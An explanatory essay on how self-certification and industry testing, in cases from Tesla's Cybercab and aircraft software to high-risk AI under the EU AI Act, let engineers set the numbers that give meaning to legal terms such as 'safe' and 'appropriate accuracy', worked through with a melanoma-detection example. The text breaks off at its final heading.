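# How Regulators' Reliance on Industry Testing Moves Policy Choices into Engineering Decisions

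## What does it mean for a regulator to rely on a company's own tests?

Many regulators let companies test whether their own products meet the law. The practice covers cars and aircraft software in the United States, computer security products in many countries, and most of the AI systems that legislators class as high-risk in the European Union. The rules require these products to be safe, secure or accurate. Someone has to decide what such a word means for a particular product, usually by choosing a number, and that person is often an engineer at the company.

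Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi without a fixed steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, is a recent example. It went into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. US law calls for safe cars, but no federal standard sets how often a driverless car may fail to brake for a pedestrian. Tesla had to set that limit itself before it put the car on the road, and it does not have to publish it. The company also declared, on its own authority, that the Cybercab meets every federal safety standard that applies to it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of car safety, sent Tesla 21 questions about that declaration. Tesla replied, but the public version of its reply reveals nothing, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

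### The basic terms

A *legal value* is a goal that legislators state in general terms, such as safety, accuracy or fairness, and that can't be tested directly. A *technical requirement* is a statement precise enough to test a product against, such as a maximum stopping distance from a given speed or a maximum error rate on a given set of images. An *implementation choice* is a decision that someone makes while building or testing a system. For example, someone has to decide how sure a car's software must be that a shape in the road is a person before the car brakes. That choice sets a *threshold*, which is the number at which a system acts or a product passes a test.

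*Testing* means measuring a product against a technical requirement. *Quality control* means the maker keeps checking that each car leaving the factory, or each new version of the software, still matches the one that passed. Regulators rely on both. NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a description of the agency's compliance office last revised in 2013, presents the office's spot checks on a few vehicles as an incentive for makers to maintain strong quality control on the rest.

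*Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy 2022), an article on self-driving cars, argues that a maker with sole control over both activities turns the law into technical requirements by itself. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger had warned of this danger in 2018. Regulators accept the arrangement because makers know their products better than outsiders do, and because an agency that tested everything itself would need far more staff and money. Products also reach buyers sooner.

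### Who does what in each arrangement

Cars in the United States are sold under *self-certification*, which means the manufacturer declares that its product meets the law and needs no approval before sale. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025) states that the agency writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards but does not certify any vehicle as complying with them. The statute requires the manufacturer to use "reasonable care" when it certifies a vehicle.

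The same statute requires each standard to be practicable, meet the need for safety and use objective terms, so a public agency has already turned "safe" into something testable for brakes, lamps and seat belts. The maker has little say over what the law means for these parts, but it can choose how to prove that it complies. SEMA, a trade association for makers of car parts and accessories, tells its members that they need some reasonable basis for a certificate. This can be an engineering analysis, a physical test or a computer simulation, and doesn't have to involve crashing a car.

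NHTSA separately tests a small sample of vehicles. Its compliance office buys them new from dealers, to get what a customer would get, and pays independent laboratories to test them. When a vehicle appears to fail, the maker may examine it, check how the laboratory calibrated its instruments and question the laboratory's staff. The agency's engineers then analyse the data. If they find strong signs of a breach, the agency can press the maker for a recall. If the maker doesn't recall the vehicles, the agency can hold a public hearing and issue a final decision.

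The test procedures in the federal standards govern only these official checks. NHTSA restated that position in a notice of interpretation. In the same notice, it withdrew its 2016 statement to Google that a manufacturer could not validly certify a car unless NHTSA could use those procedures to verify the certification. A company may therefore certify a vehicle even if its design is so unusual that the official test does not work on it.

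A maker that certifies its own vehicles also decides, at least at first, which requirements they have to meet. That decision is at issue in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Cybercab, which the agency opened on the day the service began and which covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Investigators want to know what process and data Tesla relied on, and how far its certificate depended on a judgement that some standards do not apply to a car without manual controls. Lambert's *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (2026) reports that the agency demanded answers under oath, with $139 million at stake, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026) gives the deadline as October 30. NHTSA is rewriting several of the standards in question, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, but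 insists that the old ones bind makers until it has finished.

None of those standards covers how well the software drives. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) described federal requirements for the behaviour of self-driving cars as still in development. The work is at an early stage. NHTSA plans to ask the public how the safety of such a system could be assessed, according to an entry in the federal list of planned rules hosted by the Office of Management and Budget. For now the maker writes the requirement, designs the test, runs it and keeps the results. The worry about engineers making policy applies far more to driving software than to seat belts.

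**US aircraft.** Under *delegated certification*, the regulator authorises people employed by the maker to approve parts of a product on the regulator's behalf. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) studied how this works for aircraft software, using standards documents, published papers and interviews with 18 experts who worked with either aircraft software or security products. The maker produces evidence that its software meets DO-178C, a standard that aviation authorities around the world use. The authority accredits and supervises "designated engineering representatives", who evaluate that evidence at four stages of development. Some representatives are outside consultants and others are employees of the maker. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress tightened the supervision of delegates in 2020 but kept the system.

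The evaluation's thoroughness depends on an earlier judgement about how bad a failure would be. The DO-178C standard has five levels, from A for the most critical software to E, which includes passenger entertainment. The level determines how many objectives the maker must meet and how independent the checkers must be of the developers. Outsiders cannot easily read these rules because the standard is not free. One group of researchers joined RTCA, which publishes it, to get a copy.

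**High-risk AI in the European Union.** The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most duties on the *provider*, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market. A high-risk system, such as one that helps to diagnose disease, must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act gives no figure. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that in most cases the provider may carry out its own *conformity assessment*, the procedure for showing that a product meets the law. Some systems must go to an outside "notified body".

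A provider that assesses itself must keep a technical file that records the accuracy measures it used, why they suit the system, and the accuracy it expects overall and for particular groups of people. The Act also requires providers to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use, so a hospital that buys a diagnostic system should see the result, though not necessarily the reasoning behind it.

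This regime leaves more for the company to decide than the US rules on brakes do, because no public body has yet set the number. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standards, guidelines or case law on what "appropriate" means. European standards bodies are writing *harmonised standards*, technical documents whose users are presumed to comply with the law. But Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a general AI standard cannot set error limits that make sense in every sector.

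A maker can also pay an independent laboratory to judge its product. Ferreira and colleagues describe Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. The vendor writes a Security Target, which sets the scope of the evaluation and the requirements the product must meet, and gives it to a laboratory along with its evidence. The laboratory checks the evidence against the Security Target, runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities. Another body oversees the laboratories.

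The vendor chooses the laboratory, so critics of the scheme say it can pick one that charges less, checks less carefully or finishes sooner. The vendor's control over the requirements is a separate weakness. By 2019 the United States still let vendors choose the laboratory but had dealt with much of this second weakness by accepting only evaluations against an approved Protection Profile, a common list of requirements for one type of product. The profile for web browsers, for example, covers the handling of cookies and the deletion of browsing data.

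The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires several phases of clinical trials before it lets a company sell a new drug. The company runs and pays for the trials, so this is still industry testing. The difference is that the FDA judges the evidence itself. It can demand enough data to assess the risks in detail, and it keeps the drug off the market until it is satisfied.

| Arrangement | Who writes the requirement | Who designs the test | Who runs it | Who sees the results | What the regulator can do afterwards |
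|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification (US cars) | NHTSA; the maker where no standard exists | The maker; NHTSA for its own checks | The maker; contract laboratories for NHTSA | The maker; NHTSA if it asks | Investigate, seek a recall, impose penalties |
| Delegated certification (US aircraft software) | The aviation authority, with an industry standard | The maker, to meet the standard's objectives | The maker | The maker, the authorised representative, the authority | Supervise representatives, order repairs, ground aircraft |
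| Provider self-assessment (most high-risk AI in the EU) | Legislators set the goal; the provider sets the figures | The provider | The provider | The provider; authorities on request; buyers see declared accuracy | Inspect, order a correction or withdrawal, fine |
| Outside laboratory (Common Criteria) | The vendor, or the authors of a shared profile | The vendor and the laboratory | The vendor, then the laboratory | The vendor, the laboratory, the overseeing body | Refuse the evaluation, supervise the laboratory |
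| Approval before sale (US medicines) | The FDA | The company, in phases the FDA requires | The company | The company and the FDA | Withdraw the approval |

### Checks before sale and after the fact

*Before-sale checks*, which lawyers call *ex ante*, control a product before its release. *After-the-fact checks*, or *ex post*, work through recalls, fines and lawsuits once harm or a breach comes to light. Cooper and Levy use the FDA and NHTSA as opposite examples. FDA drug approval is slow by design, and the company must produce the evidence. NHTSA lets cars reach the road quickly, but if it suspects a problem, it must find and pay for much of the evidence itself.

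How well an after-the-fact check works depends on the information that reaches the regulator. Cooper and Levy cite General Motors, which concealed a faulty ignition switch for ten years. At least 124 people died. The agency had the power to order a recall, but that power did not protect them while the company hid the defect.

NHTSA makes companies certify that their cars comply with existing standards. Cooper and Levy write that companies certify their cars as "safe", but the certificate is narrower than that. A driverless car could meet every standard and still drive badly, and its certificate would still be valid. NHTSA could then act only by treating the bad driving as a safety-related defect, which makers must report and remedy, and it would probably learn of the defect from crashes or near misses.

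A check before sale does not have to involve a regulator. An AI provider in the EU must complete its conformity assessment before it sells a high-risk system, but usually no official reviews the result at that stage. National market surveillance authorities get involved later. According to the timetable in Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, they will be able to fine a provider up to €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules from August 2027.

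Rival products can face different kinds of check under the same law. Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon owns, at first certified its own purpose-built vehicle, much as Tesla has done with the Cybercab. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), a standoff with NHTSA followed and lasted about two years, until Zoox agreed to apply for an exemption from the standards its vehicle did not meet. It received one in July 2026 and could then start charging passengers. Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Rollout of Cybercab Is Marred by Regulatory Probe* (2026) reported that Tesla had not applied for an exemption when its own service opened. NHTSA therefore ruled on the Zoox vehicle before anyone paid to ride in it, but began to examine Tesla's certificate only after the Cybercab was in service.

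## How does a word in a law become a number in a test?

Imagine an app that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Its model gives each mole a score between 0 and 1, and the app advises the user to see a doctor if the score is above 0.1. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system of this kind to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". The legislators who wrote that phrase left the choice of 0.1 to an engineer at the company.

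### From Article 15 to a setting in the software

EU product laws state the result that a product must achieve and leave the technical details to standards bodies, so that the law does not have to change whenever the technology does. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues accept that this approach has worked in many traditional product sectors. They expect more trouble with AI, because a model's errors are statistical and the harm they cause depends on where people use the model.

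The Commission first asked for harmonised standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and updated its request in June 2025. In the updated request, "accuracy" means a system's ability to do the task its makers designed it for, and the Commission warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy. The legal term is therefore much broader than the engineering term, which means the share of answers that are right. Veale, in *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, a note on the Commission's 2021 proposal, expected the final Act to use a more general term such as "performance". The final Act kept "accuracy", as the European Commission's *Article 15* page shows.

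The standard that should explain Article 15, prEN 18229-2, is still a draft. By October 2026 only one of the Act's harmonised standards, the one on quality management, had come out, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its publisher keeps up to date. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect prEN 18229-2 to set out a procedure for choosing and checking *metrics*, the formulas that turn test results into a score. They don't expect it to contain a minimum score.

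The provider carries out the remaining steps. Its engineers write a test plan that names the metrics and images, and they decide what score counts as a pass. Then they put a number such as 0.1 into the software, and that number determines who gets an alarm.

A melanoma app would probably count as a medical device, so an outside notified body would have to assess it, but the provider would still write the test plan. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that AI medical devices stay under the high-risk rules after this year's changes to the Act, apart from a narrow group that makers may certify themselves. But the German TÜV association warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a separate reform of medical device law could take AI medical devices out of the Act.

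The European Union has also postponed the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), so the August 2027 start for fines that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues gave is out of date. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as those in education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

### Choosing a metric

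Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examine four decisions that engineers make when they evaluate a model: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what score is good enough. They call these *techno-normative choices*, because each is an implementation choice that also determines which harms or errors are acceptable.

Suppose 10,000 people each photograph one mole, and 20 of them have melanoma. A miss occurs when the app clears someone who has melanoma, and a false alarm occurs when it sends a healthy person to a doctor. The table compares two invented systems, A and B, with an app that labels every mole healthy without examining it.

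| | Every mole "healthy" | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas caught, out of 20 | 0 | 19 | 12 |
| Misses | 20 | 1 | 8 |
| False alarms | 0 | 998 | 100 |
| *Accuracy*: share of all answers that are right | 99.8% | 90.0% | 98.9% |
| *Recall*: share of melanomas that the system catches | 0% | 95% | 60% |
| *Precision*: share of alarms that are right | no alarms | 1.9% | 10.7% |
| *Balanced accuracy*: average of recall and the share of healthy people that the system clears | 50% | 92.5% | 79.5% |

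The useless app, which labels every mole healthy, has the highest accuracy because 9,980 of the 10,000 people are healthy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the same figure, 99.8%, has been claimed for a real skin-cancer app. The news report they cite has a headline about accuracy "in ruling out cancer", which may refer to a different metric, the share of "healthy" verdicts that are right. A high score on that metric is just as easy to get, since the useless app also earns 99.8% on it, compared with 99.9% for B and 99.99% for A.

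The choice between A and B is harder. A catches seven more melanomas than B but raises 898 more false alarms, or about 128 for each additional melanoma caught. So A is better only if one miss is worse than about 128 false alarms. Anyone who ranks the two by accuracy has already taken a position on this, perhaps without noticing, because accuracy counts a miss the same as a false alarm.

B raises 100 false alarms to catch 12 melanomas, so it is worth using only if a missed melanoma counts for more than about eight false alarms. Below that, it would be best to have no alarms at all. B is the best of the three options if a miss counts for between eight and 128 false alarms, and A is best above 128.

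Research could narrow the disagreement by showing how many of the seven extra patients would die because their diagnosis came late, and how many of the 898 would have a harmless mole cut out. Someone would still have to decide how many needless operations are worth accepting to save one life. Engineers can write such a decision into a metric by multiplying the penalty for one kind of error by a fixed factor. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that this factor is open to ethical objection, since it puts a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service on a single scale. The objection is serious, but the engineer still has to choose. A company that releases B has accepted eight misses to avoid 898 false alarms, whether or not anyone there believes the two belong on a single scale.

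Balanced accuracy gives the sick and the healthy equal weight as groups, and in this example it favours A. Because there are 499 healthy people for every person with melanoma, one missed case counts as much as 499 false alarms. That ratio comes from the rarity of the disease, not from a judgement about how much harm each error does.

With B, an app wrongly tells seven more people that their melanoma is harmless. With A, 898 more healthy people worry, wait for an examination and take up appointments that others need. A dermatologist who saw 25 of these patients a day would need about 41 days to examine everyone flagged with A and fewer than five to examine everyone flagged with B.

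Which error matters more also depends on the system's job. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a filter that selects safe videos for children, which should have high precision because losing some acceptable videos is better than showing a harmful one. A shop that wants to catch thieves may prefer high recall and accept false alerts about honest customers, who bear the consequences.

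According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the provider has to justify its metrics in the technical file, but neither the Act nor current standards prescribe a metric for a given use or say what a justification should look like. A hospital might read in the instructions for use that B is 98.9% accurate and never learn that someone had, in effect, judged one miss less serious than 128 false alarms.

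### Balancing several metrics

An engineer who reports both recall and precision may want to combine them into one score, so that systems are easy to rank. The obvious method is to take the average, which gives A 48% and B 35%. A more common method is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either of them is low. If *P* is precision and *R* is recall, then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

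This gives A 3.7% and B 18.2%. Both methods weight recall and precision equally, but A scores higher on the average and B scores higher on F1.

The F-score has a more general form with a setting, β, that gives recall more weight as it rises:

F = (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*)

An engineer worried about misses might set β to 2, but B, which misses eight patients, would still score higher, 31% to 9%. A overtakes B only when β passes about 8.5. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that because the effect of β is not linear, it is hard to translate a known priority into a value of β, and hard for an auditor who sees only the final score to recover the priority. They find a weighted sum easier to read, though it becomes unwieldy with many metrics.

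The provider can also report recall and precision separately. This is more open, but whoever sets the pass marks then decides the balance. If the marks are 90% for recall and 1% for precision, A passes and B fails, but the results reverse if the marks are 50% and 10%.

The Act requires the technical file to break accuracy down by group, but does not explicitly require the provider to report separate metrics. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that the reasoning behind the breakdown by group may also apply to separate metrics. A combined score is the least useful to the buyer and the regulator, because they cannot work out from an F1 score alone how many melanomas a system missed.

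### Measuring on the right people

A test is informative only if the people in it resemble the people who will use the product. Suppose the provider tests A at a specialist clinic where one patient in ten has melanoma, and A still catches 95% of melanomas and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients. Among 10,000 patients, it would catch 950 melanomas and raise 900 false alarms, so its precision would be 51%, compared with the 1.9% it had among the general public. Both figures are correct, but a family doctor who relied on the clinic's figure would expect about half of all alarms to be melanomas, when only about one in 54 would be.

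The engineers must also decide which differences between people the test should reflect. The usual technique is *stratified sampling*, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics, such as sex or diagnosis, the same in each part of the data. Combining several characteristics soon leaves too few patients in each group. Two sexes, four age bands and six skin types make 48 groups, so if there are only 20 melanomas, at least 28 groups will contain none. Engineers often settle for keeping each characteristic in proportion on its own. The test set may then have the right share of women and of Black patients but too few Black women to show whether the app works badly for them.

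Other differences are easier to overlook, such as which device took a photograph and how hard a melanoma is to recognise. If the data include several photographs of one patient, the engineers may do better to put them all in either the training set or the test set, because the test is meant to show how well the app works on new patients. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that keeping them together makes it harder to balance the characteristics of individual images.

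Chance also affects the scores. A caught 19 of 20 melanomas, but with so few cases its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%, and B's anywhere from 36% to 81%. These are 95% confidence intervals, calculated by a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time. The ranges overlap, so this test alone leaves some doubt about how much better A is at catching melanoma. Engineers often estimate such a range by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing many imitation test sets from the data they have and measuring how much the score varies. Bootstrapping cannot make up for patients who are missing from the data.

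The Act covers this choice in more detail than the others, with a separate article on data that requires test data to suit the system's purpose. Much still depends on how engineers apply this requirement, so Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues want providers to disclose how they selected the test data, which characteristics they balanced and how they estimated the uncertainty.

### Deciding what is good enough

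Once there is a score, someone has to decide whether it is high enough to put the app on sale. The provider could compare the app with a dermatologist, but would have to choose between an average one and the best. The score required also depends on the app's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where a dermatologist examines high-risk patients every year, while everyone else relies on a family doctor to spot a suspicious mole. An app that replaced the dermatologist would have to do better than the dermatologist, but a lower score might be enough if it only supplemented the family doctor. When a procedure is entirely new, the provider has nothing to compare it with and has to judge directly how much harm is tolerable.

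Whether an app passes can depend on how the test plan treats uncertainty. If the plan requires a recall of at least 80%, A passes with its score of 95%. If the whole plausible range must lie above 80%, A fails, because its range starts at 75%. The strict rule protects patients from an app that scored well by luck, but the lenient rule gets the app to people sooner, which could save lives in places with few dermatologists.

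The last step is choosing the software's setting for when to raise an alarm. A and B could be the same model with a low setting for A, which raises an alarm at the slightest sign of melanoma, and a higher one for B. Some providers report a metric called AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy mole. It describes the model across all possible settings, so A and B would have the same AUROC even though A misses one melanoma and B misses eight.

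For a *calibrated* model, one whose scores are true probabilities, it is possible to work out what a setting implies about values. Let *p* be the probability that a mole is melanoma, and let a miss count for *U* false alarms. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × *U*, and raising an alarm has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. An alarm is worth raising when the first cost is greater than the second, which happens when

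*p* > 1 / (1 + *U*)

If a miss is as bad as one false alarm, the right setting is 0.5. If it is as bad as 128 false alarms, the right setting is about 0.008. Setting the imaginary app to 0.1 means treating a miss as exactly as bad as nine false alarms. An engineer who leaves the setting at 0.5 because it is the midpoint has also decided, oddly for a cancer test, that a miss is no worse than a false alarm.

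Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider the pass mark the most obviously value-laden of the four choices and urge providers to record their reasons for choosing it. Those reasons make sense only alongside the other three choices, because "at least 80%" means something different for each metric and each set of patients.

### How well should the app cope with bad photographs?

Article 15 also requires *robustness*, meaning that a system keeps performing well when conditions change or something goes wrong. Veale included it among the value-laden areas in the 2021 proposal, which required systems to be "resilient" to errors and faults. The final text requires them to be "as resilient as possible" and requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but it still gives no figure.

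To test robustness, an engineer has to decide what should stay stable, what might disturb it and how much change is tolerable. Suppose users take photographs in poor light, and A then catches 16 of 20 melanomas instead of 19, so its recall falls by 15 percentage points. The provider can call A robust if it tolerates a drop of 20 points, but not if it tolerates only 10. The people whose melanomas are missed because of this drop are those with bad lighting or, perhaps, cheap phones.

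The choice of disturbance matters just as much. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of AI that detects disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a kidney cancer model against six kinds of deliberate tampering, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested whether it could still find signs of tuberculosis in X-rays from the United States. Both teams compared AUROC before and after the disturbance, and both could fairly say they had tested robustness. But a regulator could learn nothing about tampering from the X-ray test, and little about a new population of patients from the tampering tests.

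The words "as possible" leave the engineer a choice, because making a model more robust can make it less accurate. Tamponi and colleagues mention that batch normalisation, a training technique, makes models more accurate on ordinary images but leaves some of them easier to fool. Article 15 requires both accuracy and robustness in the same sentence, so an engineer who has to give up some of one to get more of the other must decide which patients to favour.

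Veale also asked whether a laboratory test is enough or whether the provider must try the system out in real conditions as well. The final Article 15 leaves this open. Laboratory testing is cheaper and quicker for the company, but if it misses a problem, the first patients to use the product will discover it.

### Which choices carry values?

Many implementation choices are purely technical, and a public debate about the programming language of a melanoma app would be pointless. A choice involves a value judgment only if it meets two conditions. First, the other option would change who suffers from errors, or how many misses and false alarms there are. Second, people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about which option was better.

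The choice of programming language doesn't change the errors as long as the app gives the same answers in either language, so the answer to the first question is no. Suppose the engineers find a new model that catches the same 19 melanomas as A, with only 100 false alarms. Replacing A with it changes the errors, so the answer to the first question is yes. But if no group of patients does worse under the new model, nobody has a reason to prefer the old one, and the choice involves no value judgment. Moving the setting from 0.1 to 0.5 does involve one, because it trades off misses against false alarms, and two doctors who had read all the same studies could disagree about it.

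Engineers can't always answer these questions by reasoning alone, because a choice may look neutral only because nobody has tested its effects by group. For example, compressing photographs to save storage could remove contrast that the model needs on dark skin. This seemingly technical choice would then shift errors onto patients with dark skin, and the engineers would find out only if they had measured results for those patients separately.

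A check can be easy to carry out without being neutral. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* page divides the evidence for compliance into yes-or-no items, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded its robustness tests, and items that need judgement in context, such as whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use. An auditor can quickly confirm that the robustness tests were completed and recorded, but only because someone has already decided which conditions to test.

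Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, doubts that technical and ethical issues can be separated. She cites the view that every standard is implicitly an ethical one, since even the most technical has social effects. That is loosely true, but it doesn't help an engineer decide which of a hundred choices to discuss with anyone else. The two questions at least identify the choices where protecting one person disadvantages another. The problem is evidently not limited to medical tests, since Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, started from risks to fundamental rights and arrived at a similar list. Their list includes combining risks into a single figure, balancing conflicting values and setting the acceptable level of risk.

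Even when a choice plainly involves values, it may be unclear who should make it. Veale found that the proposal's rules on human oversight require someone to decide how unsure a system must be before it warns the person supervising it. He asked whether a confidence level of 80% is enough to justify a red warning. A supervisor who gets too many warnings may start to ignore them, while too few warnings let errors through. A standards body that picks the figure makes a value judgement, but if it leaves the figure to providers, Veale argued, it is "not really placing a standard on the market at all". Gornet found that standards bodies tend to avoid such hard choices by keeping their standards general, which leaves the number to the company.

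## Does control over testing amount to control over what the law requires?

When a standards body leaves the pass mark to the company, the company's engineers decide how many missed melanomas are compatible with "an appropriate level of accuracy". A court or a market surveillance authority can later find that the pass mark was too low, which would mean the law had required a higher one all along. Until then, the company's pass mark determines which apps go on sale and how they behave. So control over testing isn't the same as control over what the law requires, but it has much the same effect as long as nobody else checks the pass mark.

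### How the argument developed

Cohen (2023) traces the study of law and networked technology to two texts, Joel Reidenberg's article "Lex Informatica" and Lawrence Lessig's *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. Reidenberg asked how governments could reassert themselves in settings that networks and software had already shaped. Lessig argued that the design of a system can control behaviour as a statute does, an idea usually shortened to "code is law". If a music service's software blocks copying, its users can't copy a song, even if copyright law allows it.

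*Technologies of Compliance* (2010), by the Berkeley law professor Kenneth Bamberger, examines the software that companies use to comply with the law. It deals with risk management in finance, where regulators had chosen to emphasise general principles over detailed rules. According to Caroline Bradley's 2009 review in the online law journal Jotwell, Bamberger argued that the programmers who write this software have to interpret the law, and in doing so turn the principles back into rules. For example, if a regulator tells a bank to hold enough capital for the risks it takes, a program can't apply the word "enough", so a programmer gives it a formula and a limit. The bank's staff then work to that limit.

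Bamberger complained that the people who build such systems come from separate fields and communicate imperfectly, so a bank's managers may not fully understand how the program has changed the law they intended to follow. He also objected that "private third-parties invisible to regulators" were choosing what the law meant.

Deirdre Mulligan and Bamberger widened the argument in *Saving Governance-By-Design* (2018), which defines *governance-by-design* as the purposeful effort to use technology to embed values. *Public Law Norms for "Governance-by-Design"* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2018) gives an early example from the mid-1990s, when Congress required telecommunications networks to give law enforcement access to certain information about users.

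From four case studies, *Saving Governance-By-Design* identifies four recurring dysfunctions:

- **Overreach.** A technological fix is often too broad and too rigid to balance competing interests or adapt when circumstances change.
- **Narrow values.** Designers favour one value, or a few, and leave out others, particularly human rights.
- **Poorly equipped regulators.** Agencies, legislatures and courts often lack technical expertise, and their procedures are a poor fit for regulating technology.
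- **Hidden politics.** People settle questions that affect the public in private, or through a process that makes the answer look inevitable and apolitical.

All four could occur in the melanoma app. A setting of 0.1 applies to every user, however far they live from a dermatologist. An engineer who picks it for accuracy alone may never check the results for dark skin. The supervising authority may have no staff who can work out what 0.1 implies. Users see only whether the app advises them to visit a doctor.

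Still, Mulligan and Bamberger define governance-by-design as purposeful, and an engineer who leaves a setting at 0.5 because it's the midpoint doesn't intend to govern anyone. Cooper and Levy extended the argument to cases like this. They reasoned that when policymakers treat a trade-off in a car's software as a technical detail, the values at stake drop out of public debate, whatever anyone intended. They therefore claimed that a manufacturer with sole control over testing ends up writing the requirements. For this claim they drew on the 2018 article, which discussed voting machines among other examples, and on reasoning about how the industry works, but not on records of how manufacturers set their limits.

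That claim is about sole control. A carmaker that tests its own brakes doesn't have sole control, because NHTSA wrote the standard and buys cars to check them.

### The argument step by step

The argument can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. The law states its goal in open terms, such as "safe" or "an appropriate level of accuracy".
2. Nobody can test a product against open terms, so someone has to replace them with a precise requirement.
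3. The replacement settles which harms or errors people must put up with, and people who agree on the facts can disagree about it.
4. The maker chooses the replacement, and neither the regulator nor the public sees how.
5. People who answer to the public should decide how much harm the public must put up with, and should do so openly.

Therefore the maker has privately made a decision that belonged to the public.

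The first four premises are mainly factual, and they hold for some products but not others. US law is specific about seat belts, so the argument doesn't apply to them. But US law is open-ended about driving software, as the EU's AI Act is about accuracy.

Approving a product can mean accepting a number even when the people judging it use no formula. A panel of doctors could look through an app's mistakes and decide whether to approve it, much as a driving examiner can pass a learner without a formula. But the panel would be approving the app at one particular setting, which is a number it did not choose.

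The test matters more for AI than for older machines. As *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) explains, engineers design an engine part by part and have learned how to make sure it works as they intended, whereas in machine learning the computer derives its own rules from data. Sometimes those rules are simple enough to read. The paper describes a model that predicts from age, gender and credit score whether someone will repay a loan. It consists of three coefficients and a constant, so a regulator who disliked the weight on gender could point to it and have it changed. Reading a model with billions of parameters in this way is extremely difficult, so regulators have to judge it largely by its results, and whoever designs the test decides which results they see.

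There is limited direct evidence that engineers interpret the law themselves. For *Encoding Privacy*, Grover interviewed 14 technical workers about privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Developers interpreted particular clauses creatively to uphold "the spirit of the law", but they often regarded others, especially users, as the judges of their compliance, and they doubted that anyone could be certain of it. The sample is small and the subject was privacy, not product testing, but the study suggests that engineers can settle what a legal clause means in practice without seeing themselves as the ones who decide.

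IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022) gives a more familiar example. Employees of Intuit, the company behind the tax program TurboTax, make subjective judgements about what the US tax code means and build them into the software. Millions of people then adopt those judgements, mostly without knowing it. Tax software is fairly easy to check because the tax authority receives every return, whereas nobody outside a robotaxi company routinely receives its vehicles' braking thresholds.

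The fourth premise is weaker for drugs, because the FDA sees the company's evidence before the drug is sold. It is also weaker for high-risk AI in the EU, where the authorities can ask the provider for its reasons.

The fifth premise concerns democratic legitimacy, and no evidence about testing could prove it. Without it, the argument shows only that a company decided something in private, as companies do whenever they set a price. The threshold differs from a price because it distributes harm among people who had no say. A pedestrian never agreed to the Cybercab's braking threshold. When an app fills a dermatologist's schedule, the patients who wait longer may never have heard of the app. The premise is much less convincing when a buyer understands the risk and alone bears it.

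### Did legislators agree to this?

Elected legislators chose these arrangements, which seems to answer the charge that companies have taken a public decision for themselves. EU legislators could have put a minimum score in Article 15, but they chose to have providers pick their own metrics and record why. If a parliament can delegate a decision to a ministry, perhaps it can delegate one to a company.

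This objection is strong in the EU, where the delegation is fairly explicit. It is weaker for driving software in the United States. Congress chose self-certification for cars, but in the same statute it expected NHTSA to write objective standards for makers to certify against. The lack of a standard for driving software looks more like an omission than a decision to let Tesla set its own.

Legislators may also have delegated a question they never noticed. *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2025) points out that policymakers have no venue for discussing when to use technology to promote values, or which values should come first. If no legislator considered how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss, it is hard to argue that the legislature decided who should answer that question.

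Part of Bamberger's complaint still applies when the delegation is deliberate, because public law has traditionally held those who exercise delegated discretion to norms of accountability and legitimacy. A US agency that wants to set a number usually has to publish a proposal, take comments and analyse the likely effects, while a carmaker can pick a number for its driving software in an afternoon without disclosing it. A company given the power to choose has not seized it, but its choices still lack these safeguards.

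### Can courts and recalls correct the number?

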